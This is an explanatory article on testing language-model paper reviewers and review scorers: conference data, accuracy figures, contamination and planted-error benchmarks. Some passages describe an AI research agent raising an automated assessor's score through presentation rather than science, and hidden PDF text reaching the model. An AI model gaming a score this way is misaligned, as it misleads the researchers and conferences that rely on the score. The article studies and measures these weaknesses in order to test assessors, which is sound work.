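# Automated assessment of scientific papers and peer reviews, and how to test it for gaming

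## How papers are judged and what an automated assessor does

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers in a field to read a manuscript, criticise it and advise on whether to publish it. Automated assessment gives some or all of that work to software, now nearly always a large language model. Such a model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a document and write about it. An automated assessor is any system that scores or judges papers or reviews without a person making the judgement. Authors run such systems on their own drafts, some conferences run them on submissions, and builders of AI research agents (programs that carry out experiments and write them up) use them to grade the agents' output.

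A score of this kind is useful if it rises when the science improves and stays the same when the science does not change. Experiments can show whether authors can push the score towards "accept" without improving the science, but only after someone has decided what the score should measure. That choice is not obvious, because human reviewing combines several judgements.

### From submission to decision

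Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences. At one of the most prominent, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), authors upload their papers to OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and their reviews. Under the 2026 timetable in ICLR's reviewer guide, reviewers bid on the papers they wanted to read and then had about three weeks to write their reports. ICLR told them to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims (the only question about correctness), and how significant the work is.

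A review is mostly prose, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, but it also includes scores. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which compiles OpenReview data, lists five: soundness (whether the paper's methods and evidence support its claims), presentation (whether the paper is clear), contribution (whether it adds something of value), an overall rating, and the reviewer's confidence in that rating.

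Authors then see the reviews and answer them. They may revise the paper during this period, and reviewers may change their ratings. An area chair, the senior person who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, follows the exchange and can call the reviewers to an online meeting if the paper is borderline. Senior area chairs rank above the area chairs, and their job, according to ICLR's guide, includes calibrating decisions across area chairs and helping to decide borderline cases. The reviewers' overall ratings are therefore advice that the chairs can overrule. Other large machine-learning conferences work in much the same way, with different timetables. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, allows three rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers, each capped at 5,000 characters. NeurIPS took nearly four months in 2026 from the start of reviewing to the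 decisions.

ICLR's (2026) retrospective on the year's reviewing counts 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers rejected 779 for breaking the rules ("desk rejection"), and authors withdrew another 5,042. Of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, 5,355 were accepted. ICLR gives its acceptance rate as 27.4% of all valid submissions, but the rate among papers that got a decision was 38.9%. Anyone testing an assessor on these data has to choose which set of papers to use, because a system that rejects everything is right 61% of the time on the decided papers and 73% of the time if withdrawals and desk rejections count as rejections.

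Journals have no such cohort because an editor handles each manuscript as it arrives. The editor usually consults two or three referees and can send the paper back for revision more than once before deciding. Most journals also keep rejected manuscripts and their referee reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check an assessor against them. The existing comparisons are small. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites two recent ones that compare human and AI reviews of the same journal manuscripts, one covering 119 articles and the other 40.

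ICLR, by contrast, publishes its reviews along with the papers, including those it rejected. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the only main machine-learning conference that releases all its accept and reject decisions. That is why so much of the evidence on automated assessors comes from ICLR. Results on ICLR papers concern machine-learning research, most of it done entirely on computers, and may not carry over to a clinical trial.

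The 2026 decisions need some extra care because they rest on less complete discussions than the 2025 decisions. Midway through the discussion period, a malicious user exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of collusion and threats followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance looked similar to earlier years, which is somewhat reassuring.

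### The parts of an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is an automated assessor that reads a paper and returns a review, scores and often a recommendation. Lu and colleagues built a well-documented one, the Automated Reviewer, on OpenAI's o4-mini model. Its design follows the conference review procedure fairly closely.

The software first converts the manuscript's PDF into input the model can process. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, found that an ordinary PDF parser often mishandled line numbers, images and tables in ICLR papers, and switched to a character-recognition program. If the converter garbles a table, the model can't use the evidence in it. A converter that extracts all the text in the file may also pass along words that no human reader would see on the page.

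The model then receives a prompt that sets its task. Lu and colleagues tell the model to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and they supply the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines as a rubric, which describes the criteria and what each score means. The output has a fixed format. It contains a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns. It also gives scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level and a preliminary decision to accept or reject.

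A language model's output is partly random, so the same paper can get a 5 on one run and a 7 on the next. Lu and colleagues therefore generate five reviews per paper. The model then acts as an area chair and combines the five into one review with a final decision.

Five reviews from one model provide less independent information than reviews from five different reviewers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated new AI reviews for 60 ICLR 2026 papers and measured how similar the reviews of the same paper were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts match in content and language. Human reviews averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. AI scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Repeated sampling reduces some of the random variation, but a weakness that the model tends to overlook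 will probably be absent from all five reviews.

A conference also limits how many papers it accepts, whereas a prompt has no such limit unless the builder adds one. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The prompts included the association's reviewer guidelines but no target acceptance rate, and each model wrote three reviews per manuscript at each of several settings. Four of the six models accepted nearly every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. Verma compares this with an actual acceptance rate below 25%, although a fairer comparison would use the share of those 137 manuscripts that the conference accepted, which may differ from the rate for all submissions. Accepting nearly every paper is a failure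 by either measure. Baumann and colleagues found similar leniency in their 60 papers, which received an average rating of 7.3 from a GPT model and 6.1 from a Claude model, against 4.3 from human reviewers. If scores are too high by a uniform amount, a builder can correct for this by raising the cut-off, but that doesn't help if the assessor gives good and bad papers the same score.

Many automated reviewers now do more than prompt a model once. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods and attributes the shift partly to plain prompting, which produced reviews that were too positive and too generic. One remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. OpenReviewer, for example, is a fairly small model trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Another remedy is to split the work among several copies of a model, as in MARG, where a leader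 assigns experiments, clarity and impact to separate workers. Some systems search the literature to check novelty. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes reviews, each review gets a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that scored higher. All of these designs involve a choice about what counts as a good review, and a system trained on past reviews learns to imitate past reviewers, including their blind spots.

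### Scoring reviews instead of papers

A review scorer is an automated assessor that reads a reviewer's report and rates its quality. An automated reviewer assesses the paper instead, and a paper's quality can differ from that of its reviews. Review scorers are in demand because conferences such as ICLR, which had 76,139 reviews in a single year, receive far more than organisers can check by hand. ICLR had already tried a related tool in 2025, the Review Feedback Agent, which sent reviewers comments on their drafts. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback updated their reviews.

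Review scorers are vulnerable to gaming because signs of effort are easy to fake. Emi remarks that a long review used to suggest careful reading but can suggest the opposite now that AI-written text is in circulation. A scorer that rewards length, specific-sounding questions or a thorough tone will reward text that a model can write about a paper nobody has read.

### Who uses them, and how much

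The mildest use of an automated assessor is to give authors feedback before they submit, because they can ignore a bad comment and little depends on the score.

Conferences have different rules on AI help for reviewers. ICLR's 2026 policy let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, one banning AI assistance and the other allowing limited use. ICML's instructions for area chairs prohibit reviewers under either policy from having a model write a whole review, and prohibit area chairs from using generative AI in their own work at all. The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, supplied a labelled AI review alongside the human reviews for each of 22,977 papers.

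Triage means sorting submissions before, or instead of, full review. In 2026, ICLR used it to catch one narrow defect, references to publications that do not exist. Its software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in databases and on the web. False alarms were frequent enough that at least three people looked at every flagged paper before ICLR rejected any. Triage on overall quality would be much riskier, because an expert might never read a paper that wrongly received a low score.

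The remaining use is scoring the output of research agents, where often nobody checks the individual scores. Lu and colleagues built their Automated Reviewer to evaluate The AI Scientist, an agent that produces whole machine-learning papers. They used its scores to compare versions of the agent and concluded from them that newer language models yield better papers. The scores would rise in the same way if newer models mainly wrote more persuasively.

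Reviewers already use AI widely, though each estimate of how widely has a weakness. News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges* covers a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers in May and June 2025, in which 53% of reviewers used AI tools but only about 19% used them to evaluate methods, statistics or experimental design. For ICLR 2026, Emi ran the detection software of Pangram, the company that published the analysis, over all the reviews. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as involving AI to some degree. In a control set of reviews from 2022, the software classed no fully human review as fully AI-generated. These error rates are the vendor's own and cover only false alarms, so the share of AI text that the software misses is unknown. A detector also cannot show whether a reviewer formed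 a judgement before having a model write it up. ICLR called the accuracy of such tools "far from perfect" and alerted area chairs only to reviews that two detectors both flagged as entirely AI-written. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports survey results, which do not depend on detectors. Among the ICML 2026 reviewers who responded, 22.5% of those under the no-AI policy admitted to using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use it disallowed. The survey received 1,486 responses at a conference with over 17,000 reviewers, and people who broke a rule may be less inclined to answer. Even so, both shares are far above the roughly 1% of reviews that ICML's own enforcement caught.

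### Three things a score can match

A builder can design an assessor to predict the venue's decision, to predict the reviewers' opinions, or to judge whether the paper's claims are correct. These targets can differ widely, though people often talk as if they were the same. An invented paper illustrates the difference.

Suppose a team submits a new method for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and reports 94% accuracy, against 88% for the best earlier method. The paper reads well. Four reviewers rate it 8, 6, 6 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.5, and all lean towards acceptance. The area chair knows an older paper with nearly the same method and recommends rejection for lack of novelty. Nobody notices a sentence in the appendix showing that the team divided its data by image instead of by patient. X-rays of the same people therefore appear in both the training and test data, and the system's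 measured accuracy is higher because it recognises patients. If the data were divided by patient, its accuracy would be 87%, below the earlier method's 88%, so the paper's main claim is false.

An assessor meant to predict the decision should return "reject", and one meant to predict the reviewers' ratings should return 6.5. One meant to check correctness should report that the accuracy figure is unreliable and point to the sentence in the appendix. If the data had been divided by patient and accuracy had still reached 94%, the claim would be true, but the ratings and the decision would stay the same because they never depended on how the data was divided. An assessor that answers "reject" for this paper gets full marks against the decision whether it based that answer on the flaw, the older paper or a bias against the topic.

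A paper can also be entirely correct and still deserve rejection because it adds nothing, so a tool that checked claims perfectly would predict acceptance decisions poorly.

Reviewers' opinions and acceptance decisions agree more closely, but they still differ. Baumann and colleagues took 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human and one AI-generated review, and measured how well the average score of each kind separated accepted from rejected papers. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one; guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. Even the human average, which the area chairs could see, puts about 18% of such pairs in the wrong order. The gap probably somewhat overstates the advantage of human scores, since the human average usually pools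 more reviews per paper and so contains less noise.

Builders mostly choose the first two targets because they cost less. OpenReview supplies thousands of decisions and ratings for free, whereas learning whether claims are correct requires paying experts to check them or using papers whose faults are known in advance. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, for which 45 scientists judged individual criticisms, treats agreement with scores and decisions as a shallow proxy for whether an AI's criticisms are useful. That seems right if the assessor is meant to catch errors, but the decision is the proper target if the only aim is to forecast what a conference will decide.

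### What goes into a score

The tests in later sections are easier to compare with a little notation. Write the score that an assessor gives a paper as

S = M + P + ε

Here S is the score, and M is the part earned by scientific merit, meaning the paper's question, methods, data and results. P is the shift caused by presentation, meaning wording, framing, layout or anything else in the file that doesn't change the science. The noise term, ε, covers everything else, including random variation between runs and mistakes about the content.

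The sum is a way to keep track of the terms, which are not fully separate. A clearer description of an experiment may help the assessor credit merit it had missed. Some response to presentation is also legitimate, since ICLR has a score for it and an unreadable paper is of little use. Polish becomes a problem when it raises the score for soundness or gets an unsound paper accepted. Baumann and colleagues make "resistance to gaming" a necessary condition for automating review, meaning that nobody should be able to raise scores trivially without improving the scientific content. In the notation, easy changes to P should not change S much.

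Averaging over several runs doesn't remove the assessor's response to presentation or any mistake that the model makes on every run, so an assessor can be consistent and still be wrong. Averaging reduces only the variation between runs. If that variation is independent, the average of five reviews has one fifth of the variance of a single review. To separate the terms, a tester has to change one and hold the others fixed. If the tester rewrites a paper without changing its science, M stays fixed, and the change in score is the change in P plus some noise that mostly cancels over many papers. If the tester inserts an error into the methods without changing the style, M drops while P hardly moves, so the score should drop too.

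Goodhart's law explains why P deserves so much attention. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The law is usually shortened to say that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In peer review, good presentation has long been some evidence of merit, because people who are careful with experiments tend to be careful with prose. Once authors know that an assessor will score their papers, they have a reason to raise whichever term is easiest to raise, and an automated rewrite takes minutes while a new experiment can take weeks.

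In a hypothetical example, a paper's score is the sum of merit, presentation and noise, which vary independently across papers with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Merit then accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the variance in scores. If some authors start to tune their text to the assessor while others do not, and the variance of presentation rises to 1, merit's share falls to 1/2.25, or 44%, although the papers' merit has not changed. If tuning raised every paper's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but more papers would pass a fixed cut-off.

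The pressure to raise S depends on how the assessment is used. An author has no reason to fool an assessor when seeking private advice, but has a strong reason when facing triage. A research agent trained to raise S may try thousands of variations and keep those that raise it, without intending to deceive anyone.

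## Testing against past decisions the system has not seen

The easiest test of an automated reviewer uses papers that a conference has already judged. The tester hides the accept or reject decisions, runs the system on the manuscripts and counts how often it agrees with the conference. Nobody has to review the papers again, so the test can cover thousands of them. The test only works with held-out decisions, meaning ones the system cannot have seen in training, and much of the effort goes into making sure it hasn't seen them.

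### Setting up the test

This kind of test requires a venue that publishes its rejections. That is one reason *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which tests a language model's first-pass scores for manuscripts, uses ICLR 2026. For each submission, it records the decision (reject, poster, or "oral", a talk slot for a small number of papers) and the mean reviewer rating. The mean rating is a useful second target because it averages out some of the disagreement among reviewers.

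The decisions also have to be newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. OpenReview's pages are public, so a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on a decision and could repeat it instead of judging the paper, a problem called training-data contamination. The model in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* had a cutoff of August 2025, and ICLR released its decisions in January 2026, so the model can't have memorised them. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) likewise chose models whose cutoffs came before the ICLR 2026 submission period, which lowers the risk that they had been trained on the papers themselves. Some risk remains because many authors post preprints before they submit.

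Decisions can leak in other ways. An assessor that searches the web can find the outcome during the test, so the tester has to switch search off or limit it to documents from before the decision. The paper's file can also reveal the decision. ICLR's template prints a line on the final version of an accepted paper stating that the conference published it. Authors have usually also revised that version in response to the reviews, so the tester needs the file that the reviewers saw.

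A tester who tries several prompts and reports the best one has partly fitted the system to the test. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran six language models with five prompts each on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several computational-linguistics conferences share. For a single model, the standard deviation of the average error across prompts was up to about 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5. No prompt was best for all models, or even for one model on both accepted and rejected papers. The tester should therefore write down the prompt, the model version, the number of reviews per paper and the cut-off score before seeing any test results, and do any tuning on papers from an earlier year.

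Raw accuracy is a poor summary because conferences reject most papers. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how predictable acceptance is, uses a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers so that a system gains nothing by mostly rejecting. Balanced accuracy has the same effect on a set of any composition:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)]

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of papers rejected by the venue that the system would accept. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of papers accepted by the venue that the system would reject. With both rates and the venue's acceptance rate *a*, anyone can work out the ordinary accuracy to expect in practice:

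accuracy = *a* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − FPR)

*PaperScorer* checked a conversion of this kind and found it came within a few percent of the accuracy at natural acceptance rates. Balanced accuracy alone is not enough, because a system that passes too many bad papers can score the same as one that blocks too many good ones.

The test should use the score that the system gives the paper. *PRISM* (2026) instead rated the reviews on several measures and compared the ratings for accepted and rejected papers. It found almost no differences for five automated systems and concluded that they apply nearly the same standard regardless of a submission's merit. That conclusion seems too strong, because a review of a bad paper can be as well argued as a review of a good one and still give the paper a lower score.

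Finally, the tester should run some trivial baselines on the same papers. Accepting every paper or rejecting every paper gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Another baseline is to predict the decisions from word count alone, which shows how much of the assessor's success length could explain. *PaperScorer* found that accepted papers contain more content, figures and citations than rejected ones, and in the sample that Hatzel and colleagues used, the rejected papers were on average much shorter. An assessor that rewarded little except length would probably beat chance. *MMReview* (2025) found that language models gave longer manuscripts higher scores, out of line with human judgements.

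### The Automated Reviewer and ICLR's decisions

Lu and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer in roughly this way, using two samples of ICLR papers. The first contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the underlying model may have seen in training. The second came from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers independently.

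| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 | Share of sample accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 35% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 27% |
| Accepting everything, 2025 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 44% |

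The last row and column are calculations from the published figures. For example, rejecting every paper was right for 65% of the older sample and 56% of the newer one, so the conference must have accepted 35% and 44% of the papers in each.

Balanced accuracy fell from 69% before the cutoff to 66% after it. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that contamination may exist but had a minimal effect at most. The error margins are 4 and 3 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. The effect of contamination could also be somewhat larger than the drop, because the samples differ in year and share of accepted papers as well as in what the model may have seen.

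The human committee's balanced accuracy was also 66%, but its two error rates were reversed. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept 52% of the papers ICLR rejected (plus or minus 10 points) and reject 17% of those ICLR accepted. The corresponding human rates are 17% and 52%.

If a conference accepts 320 of 1,000 submissions, the rate at ICLR 2025, the Automated Reviewer would pass 0.83 × 320 + 0.52 × 680, or about 619 papers, of which the conference accepts 43%. A committee with the human error rates would pass 0.48 × 320 + 0.17 × 680, or about 269 papers, of which the conference accepts 57%. A paper picked at random has a 32% chance of acceptance. A pass from the Automated Reviewer raises that chance by 11 percentage points, and a pass from the committee raises it by 25. The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more informative than the committee's. The conference accepts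 14% of the roughly 381 papers the Automated Reviewer would reject, compared with 23% of the 731 the committee would reject. Across all 1,000 papers, the Automated Reviewer agrees with the conference on 59%, while rejecting every paper would agree on 68%.

Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance" and that its F1 score exceeds the agreement between human committees. The first claim holds for balanced accuracy but not for false positives. The second is true of the published numbers, but much of the lead comes from differences in the share of accepted papers in the samples. F1 combines precision, the share of passed papers that the venue accepted, with recall, the share of accepted papers that the system passed. Precision rises when the sample contains more accepted papers, even if the system's error rates stay the same.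 Accepting everything would get an F1 of 0.61 on the 2025 sample, well above the human 0.49. If 27% of the papers had been acceptances, as in the human sample, the Automated Reviewer's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.54 before the cutoff and 0.51 after it, removing most of its lead over humans.

The Automated Reviewer's false positives may result more from a lenient cut-off than from a poor ability to tell good papers from bad. Its false positive rate equals the human false negative rate, and vice versa. In a standard model of such tests, where the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, both pairs of error rates correspond to the same distance between the curves and differ only in where the cut-off lies. If that model holds, a stricter cut-off could bring the Automated Reviewer close to the human rates. Somebody would have to test this on new papers,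 and it may not be simple, because *PaperScorer* found that moving a cut-off to correct one bias sometimes produced the opposite bias. As built, the system passes about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

The human rates also come from a different conference, year and set of papers. "As good as humans" here means about as good, by one measure, as a NeurIPS committee was on those papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact, and point out that no other modern experiment provides a human figure.

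### How predictable a decision can be

The human figures come from *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). As programme chairs of that conference, they picked 10% of submissions at random and had two separate groups judge each one. Each group had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and nobody told the groups that a second copy existed. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

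The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other turned down 50.6%, so about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again. In a smaller version of the experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, that share was 49.5%.

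The first committee accepted 206 of the duplicated papers and the second accepted 195, and they agreed on 99 of these acceptances. Excluding 118 papers that authors withdrew, the second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers the first had accepted (52%) and accepted 96 of the 558 the first had rejected (17%). The human error rates in the table are these two percentages, so they describe a complete committee, with several reviewers, a discussion and an area chair. A single reviewer would probably do worse.

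With decisions this noisy, no system can agree with all of them. A steadier judge could still do better than the second committee's 66%, because that committee's own decisions were noisy too. To estimate how much better, suppose that 358 of the 764 remaining papers were certain rejections and that each committee in effect tossed a coin for the other 406. Two committees would then split on about 203 papers and both accept about 102, very close to the real counts of 203 and 99. A perfect predictor would know which papers were in which group and pass all 406. It would catch every accepted paper and wrongly pass about 203 of the 561 rejected ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Its ordinary accuracy could not exceed 73%, which is also the accuracy of rejecting everything.

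Other models also fit the counts. If each committee judges a paper's quality with normally distributed error, the limit is about 0.76. ICLR's decisions may also be more or less noisy than those of NeurIPS, so neither estimate is firm. Still, the estimates suggest that 0.66 leaves some room for improvement, and that anyone who reports a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on held-out decisions should first check for a leak.

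Finer distinctions are harder to predict. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for talks, the two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three, which is barely better than chance. An assessor's failure to tell orals from posters is therefore only weak evidence against it.

Some of this noise comes from papers with no clear answer. Beygelzimer and colleagues later asked the chairs of the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed what had happened, and received replies covering only 99 of them. In 48% of the replies, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement; in another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision. The experiment may also overestimate the noise, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers of whichever copy had the better scores.

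### Agreement with reviewers' scores

A tester can also compare the assessor's scores with the reviewers' scores, which carry more information than a yes-or-no decision. Correlation measures whether the assessor puts papers in a similar order. Mean absolute error measures how far its scores are from the reviewers' on average, so it also detects scores that are uniformly too high, which correlation misses.

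Hatzel and colleagues report both for their 984 submissions, about a third of which the conference had rejected. Their measure is lenient, because for each paper it compares the model with whichever human review came closest to the model's score. On this measure, the models' correlations with human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 averaged over the five prompts, and from 0.29 to 0.39 with the best prompt for each model. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.26, so the models look about as good as people. Within the rejected papers alone, no model averaged above 0.20.

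The models look worse on mean error. A constant guess of 2.5, the average human score rounded to the nearest half point, was off by 0.68 points on average. All six models did worse when averaged over prompts, with errors from 0.74 to 1.10. When each model used the prompt that gave it the highest correlation, only GPT-OSS-120B (0.65) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.66) beat the constant guess. The larger GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than the constant guess, at 0.69.

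A constant guess has a low mean error because reviewers' scores cluster around the middle, but it is useless for choosing between papers. If a tester reports only the mean error, a constant guess can look like the work of a competent reviewer. An assessor with a large mean error could still rank papers well, and reporting only the correlation can hide scores that are far too generous.

The scores for individual papers also varied between runs. Hatzel and colleagues ran their four open-weight models three times with every prompt. In 40.5% of cases at least one run gave a different score from the others, and in 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart. Averages over the whole dataset hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the averages would miss the problem. Hatzel and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of these 2024 and 2025 submissions in training,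 so the agreement on new papers could be weaker.

Low correlations between AI and human scores need to be judged against how little human reviewers agree with one another. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores on 60 ICLR papers, but the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.14. Their GPT reviewer's scores correlated with human scores at 0.26 and their Claude reviewer's at 0.12, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. They warn against reading much into such a small sample.

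Across all of ICLR 2026, the correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.18. If each score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, even a system that predicted the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.42 (√0.18) with a single reviewer. Its correlation with the mean of four reviewers would be about 0.68. A developer can therefore make the same system look much better by comparing it with average scores instead of single reviews, so a test report should specify which comparison was used.

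### Human scores helped to make the decision

Baumann and colleagues measured how well review scores predicted acceptance decisions on ICLR 2026 papers, and found an AUC of 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. The area chairs had the human scores when they made those decisions, and a score that helps to produce a decision will predict it whether or not the score reflects the paper's merit. The comparison therefore does not settle whether people or language models judge papers better.

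*Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) predicted decisions on ICLR papers from 2021 to 2025 using only the reviewers' ratings, and a simple threshold was correct about 91% of the time. Accuracy dropped to about 50% where reviewers conflicted and the average rating was close to the acceptance cutoff. No system could be expected to reach 91% from the manuscript if committees differ as much as they did at NeurIPS.

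The AI scores were not independent of the decisions either. They came from official ICLR reviews that Pangram's detector had classed as fully AI-generated, and the area chairs saw those reviews too. The AUCs therefore partly measure how much weight the chairs gave each kind of review. If chairs discounted the reviews that ICLR had flagged to them, that would have lowered the AUC for AI scores however good the scores were. The gap also narrowed, to 0.798 against 0.751, on the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. All the reviews together reached 0.884, as expected if the chairs considered both kinds.

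For these reasons, the gap of 0.11 is weak evidence that people recognise good papers better. A fair comparison would use people who read the paper but have no influence on whether it is accepted. The second NeurIPS committee came close to that, so its balanced accuracy of 0.66 is a better benchmark for an automated reviewer than any figure based on the reviews used to make the decision.

### Wrong papers, and papers written to please

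Conferences accept papers with serious errors, as the NeurIPS experiment showed. In some split decisions, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The conference finally rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. In an ordinary year with a single committee, some papers like these would be recorded as accepted. The test would then count a false negative against an automated reviewer that spotted an incorrect proof and recommended rejection.

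Reviewers' scores can also be a poor guide to later influence. Baumann and colleagues cite a retrospective that found no correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers. An assessor with a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on held-out decisions might find most serious errors or almost none, and the test would not show which.

They are even less informative about gaming. People who submitted to ICLR 2025 wrote for human reviewers and had no reason to tune their text to the Automated Reviewer. The test therefore contains few or no papers in which someone deliberately used good presentation to make the work look more careful than it was. Hatzel and colleagues raised the scores of some of their submissions through automated rewriting alone, although the conference's decisions on those papers had not changed. The validation also did not cover papers generated by The AI Scientist,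 which Lu and colleagues scored with the Automated Reviewer.

Repeating the test every year would help somewhat. If the assessor's agreement with a conference's decisions drops once authors know the conference uses it, one likely cause is that authors are tuning their papers to it. But this works only while the assessor's scores don't affect the decisions. Once area chairs see the scores, their decisions will partly follow them, and agreement can rise from year to year even if the assessor hasn't improved.

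## Testing with papers known to be wrong

Past decisions can't show whether an assessor catches errors, so a tester also needs papers with faults known in advance. Testers usually make these by deliberately inserting a mistake, called a planted error, into a sound paper. The right answer then doesn't depend on what any reviewer or area chair thought of the paper. The test covers only correctness, not novelty or importance.

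### Comparing a sound paper with its altered copy

The tester takes papers newer than the model's knowledge cutoff and makes a copy of each that differs only by one added error. The error should undermine something the paper claims, and a careful reader should be able to find it from the paper alone. The assessor reviews both versions several times under identical settings. For each pair, the tester records whether the assessor identifies the added error, whether it scores the altered version lower than the original, and whether it reports a serious error in the original that isn't there.

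A review should count as naming the error only if it identifies that particular error. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the planned error was to delete a scaling parameter from an equation. In its notes on the unaltered paper, a system called the use of that parameter arbitrary. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, credited the notes with finding the error, although the unaltered paper did not contain it. Teo and colleagues chose o3 as their judge instead. It almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper, and it recognised 87% of the real detections in a sample they had checked by hand.

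Testers need to measure separately whether an assessor names the error and whether it lowers the score. In a hypothetical example that shows why, a tester runs two assessors on 100 pairs and treats any score below 6 as a rejection.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered copy: names the error, rejects the paper | 10 | 15 |
| Altered copy: names the error, passes the paper | 60 | 5 |
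| Altered copy: misses the error, rejects the paper | 5 | 45 |
| Altered copy: misses the error, passes the paper | 25 | 35 |
| Sound copy: rejects the paper | 5 | 50 |

Of the 100 papers with planted errors, assessor A identifies the error in 70 and rejects 15, while B identifies it in 20 and rejects 60. But B also rejects 50 of the sound copies and A rejects only 5, so the errors raised rejections by just 10 papers for each assessor. A is more useful to an author looking for mistakes before submitting. A conference that used A for triage, however, would pass 85 of the wrong papers, including 60 whose reviews describe the error.

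A third copy, with the same passage reworded but still correct, would show whether an assessor reacts to the error or to the editing.

### How many planted errors the systems find

The early experiments were small and used models that are now out of date. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 13 short papers, each written to contain one deliberate error. GPT-4 found 7 of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). The same survey reports that Tyser and colleagues (2024) compared scores before and after inserting flaws and found that the models reacted to overclaiming, citation problems and theoretical errors. *FLAWS* (2025) has 713 pairs of papers and errors, with each error serious enough to invalidate a claim. GPT-5, the best model at the time, identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

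Teo and colleagues at Sakana AI built their set from 257 papers published at five AI conferences. At first they had a model contradict randomly chosen sentences, but this mixed central claims with trivial details. They then had a model map each paper as a graph of claims, evidence, methods and theorems, with links showing what supports what. Another model rewrote one passage to contradict its original point, and software rebuilt the PDF. This produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. More links between the contradicted point and the nearest main claim indicate a more minor error.

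| System | Contradictions of a main claim found | All contradictions found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Layered Review, four reviews | 73.4% | 41.0% |
| Multi-Layered Review, one review | 60.8% | 28.3% |
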